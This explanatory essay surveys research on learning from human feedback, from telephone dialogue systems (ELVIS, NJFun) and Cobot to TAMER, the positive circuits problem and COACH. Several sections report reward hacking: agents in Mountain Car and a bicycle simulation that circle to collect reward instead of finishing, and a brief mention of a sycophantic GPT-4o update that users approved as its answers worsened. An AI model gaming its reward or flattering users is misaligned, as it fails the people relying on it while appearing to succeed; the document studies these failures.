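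With only two options, there is no such compromise. Suppose 60% of annotators want comfort and choose the warm reply nine times in ten, while 40% want instructions and choose the blunt reply nine times in ten. The warm reply wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of 0.32, as if everyone slightly preferred warmth. The true gaps are +2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second, so the learned gap matches neither. If policy optimisation then pushes the chatbot towards whichever reply scores higher, it will send the warm one to almost everyone, including people in the second group, who would reject it nine times in ten.

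Disagreement between annotators can also look like inconsistency. For example, one annotator might rank three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the pooled choices are circular even though each annotator's choices are consistent.

More data of the usual kind will not reveal the split, because a divided crowd and a uniformly lukewarm one both choose the warm style 58% of the time. To tell them apart, an engineer has to see the same person judge several similar pairs. An annotator would choose the same style twice in a row 82% of the time in the divided crowd, but only 51% of the time in the lukewarm one, where everyone has a 58% chance of choosing the warm style. So a dataset needs to record who made each judgement and include enough judgements from each person.

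Statisticians have several ways to handle such records. Bradley fits scores to each group and tests whether they differ. If nobody knows the groups in advance, a mixture model can estimate them along with their scores. Cattelan reviews models with random effects, which allow one person's judgements about the same item to be correlated. All of these methods have more unknowns to estimate, and a mixture model also requires someone to choose the number of groups. Even with correctly fitted groups, designers must still choose whose score the chatbot should maximise, unless it can tell which kind of user it is talking to. Isbell's 2001 agent kept separate value functions for its users, but it interacted with the same people repeatedly.

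Recent RLHF papers mention the problem more often than they measure it. Liu and colleagues call human feedback "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous" and list differences between annotators as a research topic for statisticians. That description is reasonable, but it does not show how often a single score misleads a chatbot's designers. The cause is present wherever a company pools annotators with different tastes. Whether the damage is as large as in the pork example depends on the prompts, and it is likely to be greater for tone or politics than for arithmetic.

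### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities. If a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep the same answer whatever the gaps between scores, as long as the scores are in the correct order. On this view, many of the problems with variances and units do not matter.

They tested the argument with a method simpler than fitting score differences. They labelled every winning answer 1 and every losing answer 0, trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single answer, and used its output as the score. They compared this with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the main test, each reward model chose the best of 500 answers, and a separate, trusted reward model graded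 the choice.

The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The label-quality tests covered error rates from 5% to 38%, a range that Sun and colleagues consider realistic for human annotators.

This is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss is not essential, but it has little bearing on the old objections because the annotators were simulated. A reward model supplied the true scores, and the program added errors that became rarer as the gap between two answers grew, following the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated annotators therefore had one common scale, no circular preferences and no differences in taste. The classifiers did better even though the Bradley-Terry assumptions held, so violations of those assumptions can't explain their advantage,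 which may come from how each method handles noisy labels.

The argument from order also doesn't cover all of RLHF. Choosing the best of 500 answers depends only on their order, but policy optimisation with a KL penalty also depends on the size of each score. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy then gives each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With scores of 0, 1 and 3, it gives the top answer 84% of the time and the middle one 11%. Raising the middle score to 2 keeps the order the same but changes these figures to 71% and 26%.

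The argument also assumes that a correct order exists. One does for a single annotator with settled preferences, but when the crowd is divided 60 to 40 over the warm and blunt replies, either order is wrong for a large group of people. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier trained on the same pooled labels cannot change that.

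## Predicting user satisfaction to train telephone dialogue systems

In the late 1990s, researchers at AT&T Labs asked people to phone a computer and rate the call afterwards. They fitted a formula to predict the ratings, then used its predictions to train the computer's side of the conversation. This work included all three steps of RLHF more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

Telephone systems of the time read out email or looked up train times, and they often misrecognised speech. A designer could make the system ask for one item at a time ("Which sender?"), which kept callers to words it was likely to recognise. Or it could let callers make a whole request at once, which was quicker but led to more mistakes. Neither call length nor task completion was enough on its own to decide which design was better. For example, making callers confirm every sentence annoyed them without necessarily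 helping them finish.

### The PARADISE formula

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction to decide how much success and cost should count. Researchers give callers set tasks, log the calls and survey each caller afterwards. A linear regression then finds the weights on the logged measurements that best predict the survey score:

performance = *α* × N(*κ*) − Σ *w*ᵢ × N(*c*ᵢ)

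Here *κ* measures task success, each *c*ᵢ is a cost such as the number of turns, and *α* and *w*ᵢ are the weights. N converts each measurement to the number of standard deviations above or below its average, which puts seconds and turns on the same scale.

The success measure, *κ*, corrects for luck. It equals (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items that the caller and the system got right and P(E) is the share expected by chance. If they got 95% right and 50% was expected by chance, *κ* is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

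### Two calls to ELVIS

Those figures come from Walker, Hindle and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*. The agent, ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. Twelve people made three calls each, half of them to a version that asked for one item at a time and half to a version that accepted whole requests. After each call they answered nine questions, such as whether ELVIS had understood them and whether they would use it regularly. The regression gave:

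performance = 0.63 × N(recognition score) − 0.32 × N(user turns)

The recognition score is roughly the share of the caller's meaning that ELVIS understood. It averaged about 0.81, and callers took about 19 turns. The table applies the formula to two invented calls, with assumed standard deviations of 0.15 for recognition and 6 for turns.

| Call | Recognition | Turns | Calculation | Predicted performance |
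|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but well understood | 0.96 | 28 | 0.63 × 1 − 0.32 × 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Short but often misheard | 0.66 | 13 | 0.63 × (−1) − 0.32 × (−1) | −0.31 |

The long call scores higher, although the caller had to speak more than twice as often. If the first caller had hung up with the wrong phone number, the prediction would still be 0.15, because the formula has no term for success. Callers had completed the task in 33 of the 36 calls, and a regression can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies. The omission does little harm when the formula is used to describe those 36 calls, but it is riskier in a reward, because a system could become worse at the task without losing any predicted satisfaction.

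### How well the formulas carried over

Two later studies fitted the same kind of formula. Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, studied TOOT, which gave train times. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, studied ELVIS again with more callers.

| System | Callers and calls | Weights | Variance explained |
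|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS, first study | 12 and 36 | recognition 0.63, user turns −0.32 | 42% |
| TOOT | 20 and 80 | recognition 0.45, task success 0.33, elapsed time −0.14 | 55% |
| ELVIS, larger study | 73 and 219 | recognition 0.54, reported completion 0.27, rejections 0.15, interruptions −0.09 | 39% |

Explaining 42% of the variance means a correlation of about 0.65 between predicted and actual satisfaction. Some of the remaining variance probably reflects differences between callers. In the first ELVIS study, callers disagreed significantly about how slow the system was and how easy it was to understand. The original PARADISE paper includes an example that explains 92% of the variance, but the example uses invented data.

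Speech recognition had the largest weight each time, while the other terms differed. Task success mattered for TOOT, where it varied much more. Callers succeeded in 55% of calls to the ordinary version and 80% of calls to a version that let them change how it conducted the conversation.

The larger ELVIS study also gave a positive weight to rejections, where the system says that it did not understand. Callers may prefer this to a wrong guess. But the recognition score already took rejections into account, so overlap between the two terms could also explain the positive weight. Either way, the weight would reward a program maximising the formula for rejecting more sentences. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, list the choice of measurements and the effects of normalisation among the problems that users of the method had neglected.

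Walker also tested the larger formula on calls that were not used to fit it. It explained 38% of the variance in those calls, compared with 37% in the calls used for fitting. This is good evidence against overfitting, but all the calls involved the same system and tasks. The PARADISE paper had urged caution in applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and recommended repeating the fit across many of them.

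Some weights might even need the opposite sign for other kinds of system. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues note in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) that designers of task systems want short dialogues, while designers of social chatbots usually want long ones. Callers' experience also mattered in the first ELVIS study. Predicted performance for the version that accepted whole requests rose from −0.27 on callers' first task to 0.125 on their third, as they learned what they could say. A formula fitted to beginners could therefore favour a style that no longer suits callers once they have more experience.

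### Training ELVIS on predicted satisfaction

Walker used the larger formula as the reward for reinforcement learning. During the 219 calls, ELVIS had chosen at random among several strategies for taking the initiative, summarising a folder and reading out messages. The formula scored each finished call, and the algorithm worked backwards from the scores to find which choices tended to lead to high ones. Task completion alone would not have distinguished the strategies, because callers could finish their tasks with any of them.

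The algorithm chose to ask for one item at a time and to start reading the first matching message immediately. When six new people made 18 calls to the trained system, average satisfaction was 31.7 out of 40, compared with 27.5 during training (*p* = 0.047, where *p* is the chance of a difference this large if the training had no effect). Walker surveyed these callers instead of relying on the formula, so the gain was in reported satisfaction, not just predicted satisfaction.

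The gain is smaller when measured against only the training calls in which the system already asked for one item at a time. Those calls scored 28.9, so the other changes added at most about 2.8 points. The overall training average was lower because it included calls in which callers could take the initiative, which scored only 25.0. Average call length also rose, from 312 to 369 seconds. Before the test, Walker had slightly altered the learned policy because it depended on callers' progress on their assigned tasks, information that a system in ordinary use would not have.

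Like a reward model, the formula could score new calls without a new survey. However, someone still had to compare recordings with the recogniser's output to calculate the recognition score.

### NJFun, step by step

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues trained NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. Walker was on the team, but this time, instead of using satisfaction as the reward, the researchers gave a call +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. A program could calculate this from the logs. NJFun therefore learned from conversations with people but not from their judgements, whereas Cobot, which some of the same researchers built, learned from rewards that people gave it directly.

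The team next reduced the record of each call to seven features that NJFun would use to choose what to say, because a complete record would make almost every call unique. The features included which item the system was asking about, the speech recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This left 62 possible states. In 42 of them, NJFun had two sensible options, such as asking an open or a narrow question, or confirming an answer or moving on, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, more than four trillion.

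To collect data, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls while NJFun chose at random between the options. It opened 155 calls by asking for an activity and 156 by asking "How may I help you?" The designers had already ruled out foolish actions, so even random choices produced a usable conversation.

The researchers then used the calls to estimate a Markov decision process, a model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For example, if NJFun asked callers to confirm the name of a town 20 times in some state, and they said yes 15 times and no 5 times, the estimated probabilities of those answers would be 0.75 and 0.25.

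The last step works backwards from the end of the call. Suppose that, with the best later choices, a "yes" state is worth 0.6 and a "no" state −0.2. Confirming is then worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.40. If moving on without confirming is worth only 0.1, the policy should confirm. In general:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q* is the value of action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the immediate reward, and the sum covers every possible next state *s*′. The algorithm recalculates these values until they converge. Under the resulting policy, the system opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions if that failed, and mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser had low confidence.

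### Completion rose and opinions did not

Another 21 employees made 124 calls to the trained system.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Overall verdict (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
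| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The p-value for the improvement in exact completion is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a footnote, Singh and colleagues call such results a trend, but their discussion describes the improvement as significant. The evidence of improvement is stronger on the partial-credit measure, which they did not optimise.

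None of the five survey measures changed significantly. Callers gave fewer very good and very bad ratings, but the researchers had no firm explanation for this shift towards the middle. With only 21 test callers, the study could have missed a modest change in opinion. The reward may also have defined success more strictly than callers did. If NJFun missed the town's name and searched the whole state, the call counted as a failure even though the caller might still hear about a suitable winery.

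The learned policy's effect also varied across tasks. Completion fell from 66% to 55% on the first two tasks, a drop that could easily be chance, and rose from 46% to 69% on the last four. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited experienced callers, who had supplied most of the training data. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the policy may instead have suited the later tasks.

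The estimated model predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the policy it selected, equivalent to completing 77% of calls, but the average with new callers was 0.274. Part of this gap may come from how the policy was chosen. When an algorithm searches trillions of policies using data from 311 calls, the policy with the highest estimated reward is likely to be one whose reward is overestimated by chance. Researchers later measured a related problem, over-optimisation, in text generators.

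Beating random choices is also easier than beating a good designer's policy. Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with five standard ones, using the training calls that happened to follow each policy. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 calls, but those calls had helped to select it. A simple policy of asking open questions and confirming every answer averaged 0.27 over 11 calls, almost the same as the learned policy's average with new callers. Eleven calls are too few to show that the two policies perform equally well, but it is unclear whether the learned policy was better than a hand-designed one.

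### Learning the reward from conversations

Outside an experiment, callers have their own goals, so a system's success can't be measured against a task known in advance. Some conversations have no task to complete. At the Japanese telephone company NTT, for example, Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues used satisfaction ratings to train an agent to listen.

In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami instead learned a reward from comparisons of dialogues. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses only example dialogues, while comparisons also show which examples are better. They calculated the comparisons from annotators' ratings, much as UltraFeedback later did, so any inconsistency in the ratings carries over into the comparisons.

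*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) mentions Sugiyama's work but describes asking users to rank pairs of dialogues as impractical for real applications. A caller takes part in only one call at a time and would have to go through two whole conversations to judge a pair. The paper's system, which recommended restaurants in Cambridge, asked each caller at most one feedback question: "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

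Callers' reports of whether they had succeeded were often unreliable. In one example, a caller who was supposed to get a restaurant's phone number and address asked only for the number, thanked the system and reported success. Other callers answered carelessly. An earlier remedy was to train only on calls where the caller's report agreed with an objective check. This requires knowing the caller's task, and the team had to collect about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

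Su and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy at the same time. A neural network condensed each call into 64 numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then compared these with the numbers from earlier calls and estimated the probability of success, allowing for random errors in callers' answers. After an initial period, the system asked the caller whether the call had succeeded if this probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used its own prediction. A successful call earned 20 points, minus one for each turn.

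Each version of the system asked for feedback about 150 times in 850 calls. Between calls 500 and 850, callers reported success in 90.9% of calls, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every caller and trained directly on the answers. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers measured it using callers' reports of success, which they considered unreliable.

The reward model was much better at recognising success than failure. Across three training runs, it made its own predictions for 2,096 calls, and 95% matched the callers' answers. But callers reported success in 90% of these calls, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. Of the 204 calls that callers considered failures, the model identified only 52%, so the policy received the full reward for nearly a hundred failed calls. Selective questioning could not correct these mistakes during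 training, because the system asked callers only when the model was uncertain, and the model was confident in these predictions.

### Why researchers simulated callers

A learning algorithm can use far more conversations than volunteers will provide. NJFun's designers managed with 311 calls by allowing only 62 states. Other researchers wrote programs that played the caller, which gave them as many conversations as they wanted. Simulation also let a system try actions that would annoy a real person. According to Singh and colleagues, for example, the simulations by Esther Levin and co-authors let a system say goodbye at the start of a call.

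A simulated caller has a known goal, so a program can label every call correctly without asking for a rating. Real callers forget part of their task, change their behaviour as they gain experience and report success when they got only half of what they wanted. According to Walker, Levin's simulated user exchanged meanings with the system instead of speech. This left out speech recognition, although it was the strongest predictor of satisfaction in all three PARADISE formulas.

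Su and colleagues tested how much simulation hurt performance by including a reward model trained on 1,000 simulated calls. After the first 300 real calls, the policy trained with this model did worse than the one that learned from callers' answers. Between calls 400 and 500, it succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the other policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simulated callers were therefore a fairly good substitute for real ones in a narrow task such as finding a restaurant. But they were expensive to build, and the researchers' main objection was that they only roughly resembled real callers.

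### The same problems with language-model assistants

The old formulas are of little use for a chatbot because typed conversations have no speech to mishear. But a reward can still cover only part of what makes a conversation good. With NJFun, task completion rose while callers' opinions stayed about the same. By contrast, users approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 while its answers got worse. Similarly, the Cambridge caller who reported success without getting the address didn't notice what was wrong with the conversation.

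This is only a partial recurrence, because none of these telephone studies showed that training on callers' approval made a system worse at its task, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of its thumbs-up data. The old remedy of checking approval against an objective result can work for mathematics or programming, where a program can test the answer. It does not help with the nervous speaker, where there is no correct answer to check against.

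The problem of unreliable ratings has more clearly recurred. In a 2026 study, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people gave different scores to identical exchanges, much as the Cambridge callers gave inconsistent answers. Su's method of allowing for random errors should help if mistaken ratings are too high as often as they are too low. It would help less with the systematic bias that Ghafouri and colleagues suspect, or with callers who forget part of their task, because their mistakes all make the system look better.

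The evidence on simulation is less direct, because the simulated annotators that Sun and colleagues and Kompatscher and colleagues used in 2025 judged finished outputs, whereas the telephone researchers simulated people taking part in a conversation. A chatbot trained with another language model playing the user would be a closer match. To test this approach, researchers could adapt the Cambridge experiment by training one version with simulated users and another with real ones, then letting real people use both.

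## People giving rewards while the agent acts

The people who phoned ELVIS and NJFun gave their opinions after the call. In other experiments, people rewarded or punished an agent while it acted, much as an owner trains a dog. This is easy for the trainer, who only has to notice good or bad behaviour and press a button. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm treats each press as reward to accumulate, and trainers often meant something else by it.

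### Cobot and the falling average

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online world where people typed speech and actions in shared rooms. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) describe in *Cobot* how its users trained it. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people who agree with a slogan join in. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment.

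Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, so at most about one action in twenty received any feedback.

The average reward per action fell over the five months, which would normally mean that the agent was not learning. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Users grew bored, so an action that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. Users also stopped responding once Cobot did what they liked. If someone rewards ten of the first 50 roll calls and only two of the next 50, the average drops from 0.2 to 0.04, even though neither Cobot's behaviour nor the person's taste has changed.

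The most active trainer, User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot's policy for User M came to choose them 99% of the time, yet User M responded less and less often. Total feedback from all users, both rewards and punishments, also fell. If users had simply become annoyed with Cobot, they would probably have punished it more. They may have been content with its behavior or lost interest in the whole experiment, but the logs are not enough to tell which.

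Cobot kept a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward each action would bring from that person. When several users were in the room, it combined their policies. The designers expected tastes to differ, and a single score fitted to everyone's feedback would have blended them. They also wanted users to see results quickly, and a single value function that accounted for which of some 250 people were present would have needed far more feedback than Cobot received. Separate functions also limited the influence of enthusiasts such as User M, who supplied 19% of all the feedback.

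Most users gave Cobot too little feedback for it to learn much. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the vast majority Cobot's policy stayed close to random choice. The evidence that it learned comes from a handful of dedicated trainers.

### Baking a cake with Sophie

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied the trainers more closely. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also attach a reward to an object, although the learning algorithm ignored which object they chose. All but one taught Sophie the task.

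The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them as hints. While Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray on it. These rewards only make sense as suggestions to pick the object up, since leaving it there was not an achievement. But the algorithm credited each reward to Sophie's last action.

Participants also favored positive rewards, which made up 69.8% of each person's rewards on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot. Another possibility is that they stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

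People changed their teaching as they worked out how Sophie learned. Many tried rewarding particular objects, noticed that it made no difference and stopped. They also gave rewards increasingly often over the first three quarters of the session, whereas Cobot's users had given fewer over time. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their feedback was helping, and how often people give rewards depends partly on what they think the rewards do. A single session with a clear goal may also hold people's attention better than five months in a chat room.

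In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) then changed the game to suit the way people taught. One version let players click on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, separately from giving a reward. Sophie learned the task in 54.9% fewer actions, with 37.5% fewer failed attempts. Some of that gain must come from the extra information, since each click limited Sophie's next move to actions involving the chosen object.

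In another version, Sophie responded to a negative reward by undoing its last action where possible. Among nearly 100 online players, this cut failures by 37%. The total number of actions fell by only 12%, which could be due to chance. In a third version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use next. Players then gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few.

### TAMER predicts the trainer's reward

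*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed that the agent learn to predict its trainer's rewards. Stone had also worked on Cobot. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested the method on Tetris and Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one.

Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 0.2 for dropping a Tetris piece over a gap, and the trainer gives −1. The error is −1.2, so TAMER lowers its prediction for that placement and for others with similar features. On each turn, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the trainer gives no reward, TAMER does not change its predictions, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. It can therefore keep using those predictions after the trainer leaves.

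In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. TAMER treated each reward as a response to the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and spread the credit over them.

In experiments with Tetris and Mountain Car, people's feedback helped agents most at the start of learning. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines by their third game. The best comparable program that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched for a whole policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, 19 trainers gave their agents an early lead over a standard learning algorithm, but a well-tuned version of that algorithm caught up after about five attempts.

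Like RLHF, TAMER has a reward model, but it does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it. For example, someone who praises a car for rolling backwards before climbing a hill presumably knows that it needs the run-up. The agent therefore only has to choose the action that the trainer would praise now.

### When circling pays better than finishing

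An agent that adds up future praise can earn more by never finishing the task. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk up a path and into the house. The owner gives 2 points for a step towards the house, −1 for a step back and 10 for going in, which ends the lesson. From the doorstep, the dog can go in and collect 10, or it can keep stepping back and forward again, gaining 1 point each time and eventually earning more than 10.

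The better choice depends on the discount factor, *γ*, which sets how much later rewards count. A reward *n* steps away is multiplied by *γ*ⁿ. Circling forever is therefore worth −1 + 2*γ* − *γ*² + 2*γ*³ − …, which equals (2*γ* − 1)/(1 − *γ*²) when *γ* is below 1.

| Discount factor | Value of circling forever | Value of going in | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 10 | circling |
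| 0.99 | 49.2 | 10 | circling |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 10 | going in |
| 0 | −1 | 10 | going in |

The agent starts to prefer circling when the discount factor rises above about 0.95. With no discounting, raising the final reward to 1,000 would not help, because an agent with unlimited time could still earn more by circling. TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0, so it avoids this problem.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the positive circuits problem. They argue that it should be common because people are generous with praise. In earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Designers had already been discounting future reward heavily, apparently without noticing the pattern, with a factor of 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie.

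To test the idea, Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to 19 people's feedback in Mountain Car and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. At a factor of 1, all 19 models produced agents that failed to reach the goal within 400 steps, the worst possible result. At 0.99, 18 did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted reward at a factor of 1 than at 0. This is reward hacking, and it could happen even with a model that perfectly predicted a generous trainer's praise.

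The trainers had originally taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if the agents had maximized long-term reward. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a small maze, whose discount factor was fixed at one of five values. Agents were still less successful at higher discount factors. Some trainers adapted, including one who reported that only the punishment key seemed to work on an agent with a factor of 0.9. But 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

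Heavy discounting may leave an agent stuck when something blocks its usual path, because it has only learned which steps earn praise. An agent that values reaching the house can look for another way in.

### The bicycle and the safe bonus

An earlier agent with no human trainer had also learned to collect rewards in a loop. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained it to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Their program rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. Human trainers make such loops more likely because they tend to give rewards generously.

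The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when a designer can safely add bonuses to an existing reward, a practice called reward shaping. The designer gives every situation *s* a score, Φ(*s*), such as how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is:

bonus = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With no discounting, the dog loses exactly as many points by leaving a good position as it earned by reaching it. If the doorstep scores 2 points more than the spot behind it, stepping forward earns 2 points and stepping back loses 2, so the dog gains nothing by circling. Ng and co-authors proved that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best, and that any other form can change it in some environment.

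Their rule keeps added rewards from distorting a reward function that is already correct, but a person training an agent by hand has usually not written one down. To follow the rule, the trainer would also have to keep track of the rewards given, so that the agent never gained net reward by leaving a state and returning to it. Knox and Stone thought this might be "severely unnatural for a trainer".

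Knox and Stone (2014) instead kept the agent far-sighted and changed the task so that reaching the goal no longer ended it. In the dog example, suppose that going in puts the dog back one step short of the doorstep and the lesson continues. Going in and walking up again earns 12 points every two steps, while stepping back and forth earns 1. They found that removing the ending reduced the problem and sometimes eliminated it. Agents using their new algorithm, VI-TAMER, then learned well from human reward while taking the future into account.

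This is the best evidence for treating people's feedback as plain reward, and it fits the earlier successes. Cobot's conversation in the chat room had no end point, and neither did the task of a prosthetic arm that other researchers trained by reward in 2011. The approach is riskier when finishing the task ends the praise, because the agent may avoid finishing.

### Praise as a message

Researchers can also use loops to find out what trainers mean by their rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), give the example of a two-year-old whose parents offer candy for using the toilet. The child could conclude that the toilet is a good source of candy, or that using it is the right thing to do. In the second case, the candy is a message about what the parents want.

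A learner that treats praise as a message uses it to infer what behaviour the teacher wants. Suppose it thinks a step along the path is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that teachers praise right steps 90% of the time and wrong steps 20% of the time. Praise for the step raises the learner's probability that it is right from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 82%, and praise for the same step a second time raises it to 95%. Further praise adds very little information, so the learner has no reason to walk in circles to get more.

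Teachers who expect a learner to maximise rewards should avoid creating loops of actions that earn a net reward, or remove them once the learner starts exploiting them, whereas teachers who use rewards as messages have no need to. Ho and colleagues tested this in three sets of experiments in which people taught virtual dogs to follow a path. In some, the dogs' behaviour was fixed in advance. In others, people taught learning algorithms that either maximised rewards or interpreted them as messages. People showed a strong bias towards using rewards as messages. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), the group's first report, had reached the same conclusion from two experiments.

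People also seem to expect others to read punishment this way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed a message.

This helps explain why people rewarded Sophie's empty bowl. A person who thinks of the reward slider as a way to communicate will naturally use it to tell Sophie which object to use next.

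### COACH and praise for improvement

TAMER also treats feedback as a comment on behaviour, but it assumes that the trainer would always give the same action the same reward. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

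Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route, and participants scored the first step from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step |
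|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Alright: took the slow route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The step received praise if it was an improvement and blame otherwise. The scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

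*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the value of an action, as in NJFun's calculation, and *V* is the expected total reward if the agent behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the slow route 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The slow route then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a bad dog, 6 − 6 = 0 for an alright dog and 6 − 10 = −4 for a good one.

The middle group does not fit this formula. An "alright" dog that repeats its usual route should get a score near zero, but it got the lowest average of the three groups. Participants may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of their feedback. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but weaker evidence that feedback follows the advantage function.

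The COACH algorithm uses feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes the latest actions more likely, blame makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change would improve. Trainers cannot see the policy, so they must estimate it by watching the agent.

COACH also suits trainers who praise less as the agent improves. Once an agent reliably takes the best action, the advantage of that action is zero, because it is no better than the agent's usual behaviour. This would explain why Cobot's contented users gave less feedback, although the researchers note that trainers also give less feedback when they are tired.

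TAMER can go wrong when trainers give less praise over time, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed on a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it one more reward. The robot then moved forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction below the one for moving. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have made staying more likely.

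COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried on the robot, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons. One of the co-authors did all the training, using the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for, so the comparison shows that TAMER can forget in this way but not how often it would with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to agents that learned from raw images in the game Minecraft.

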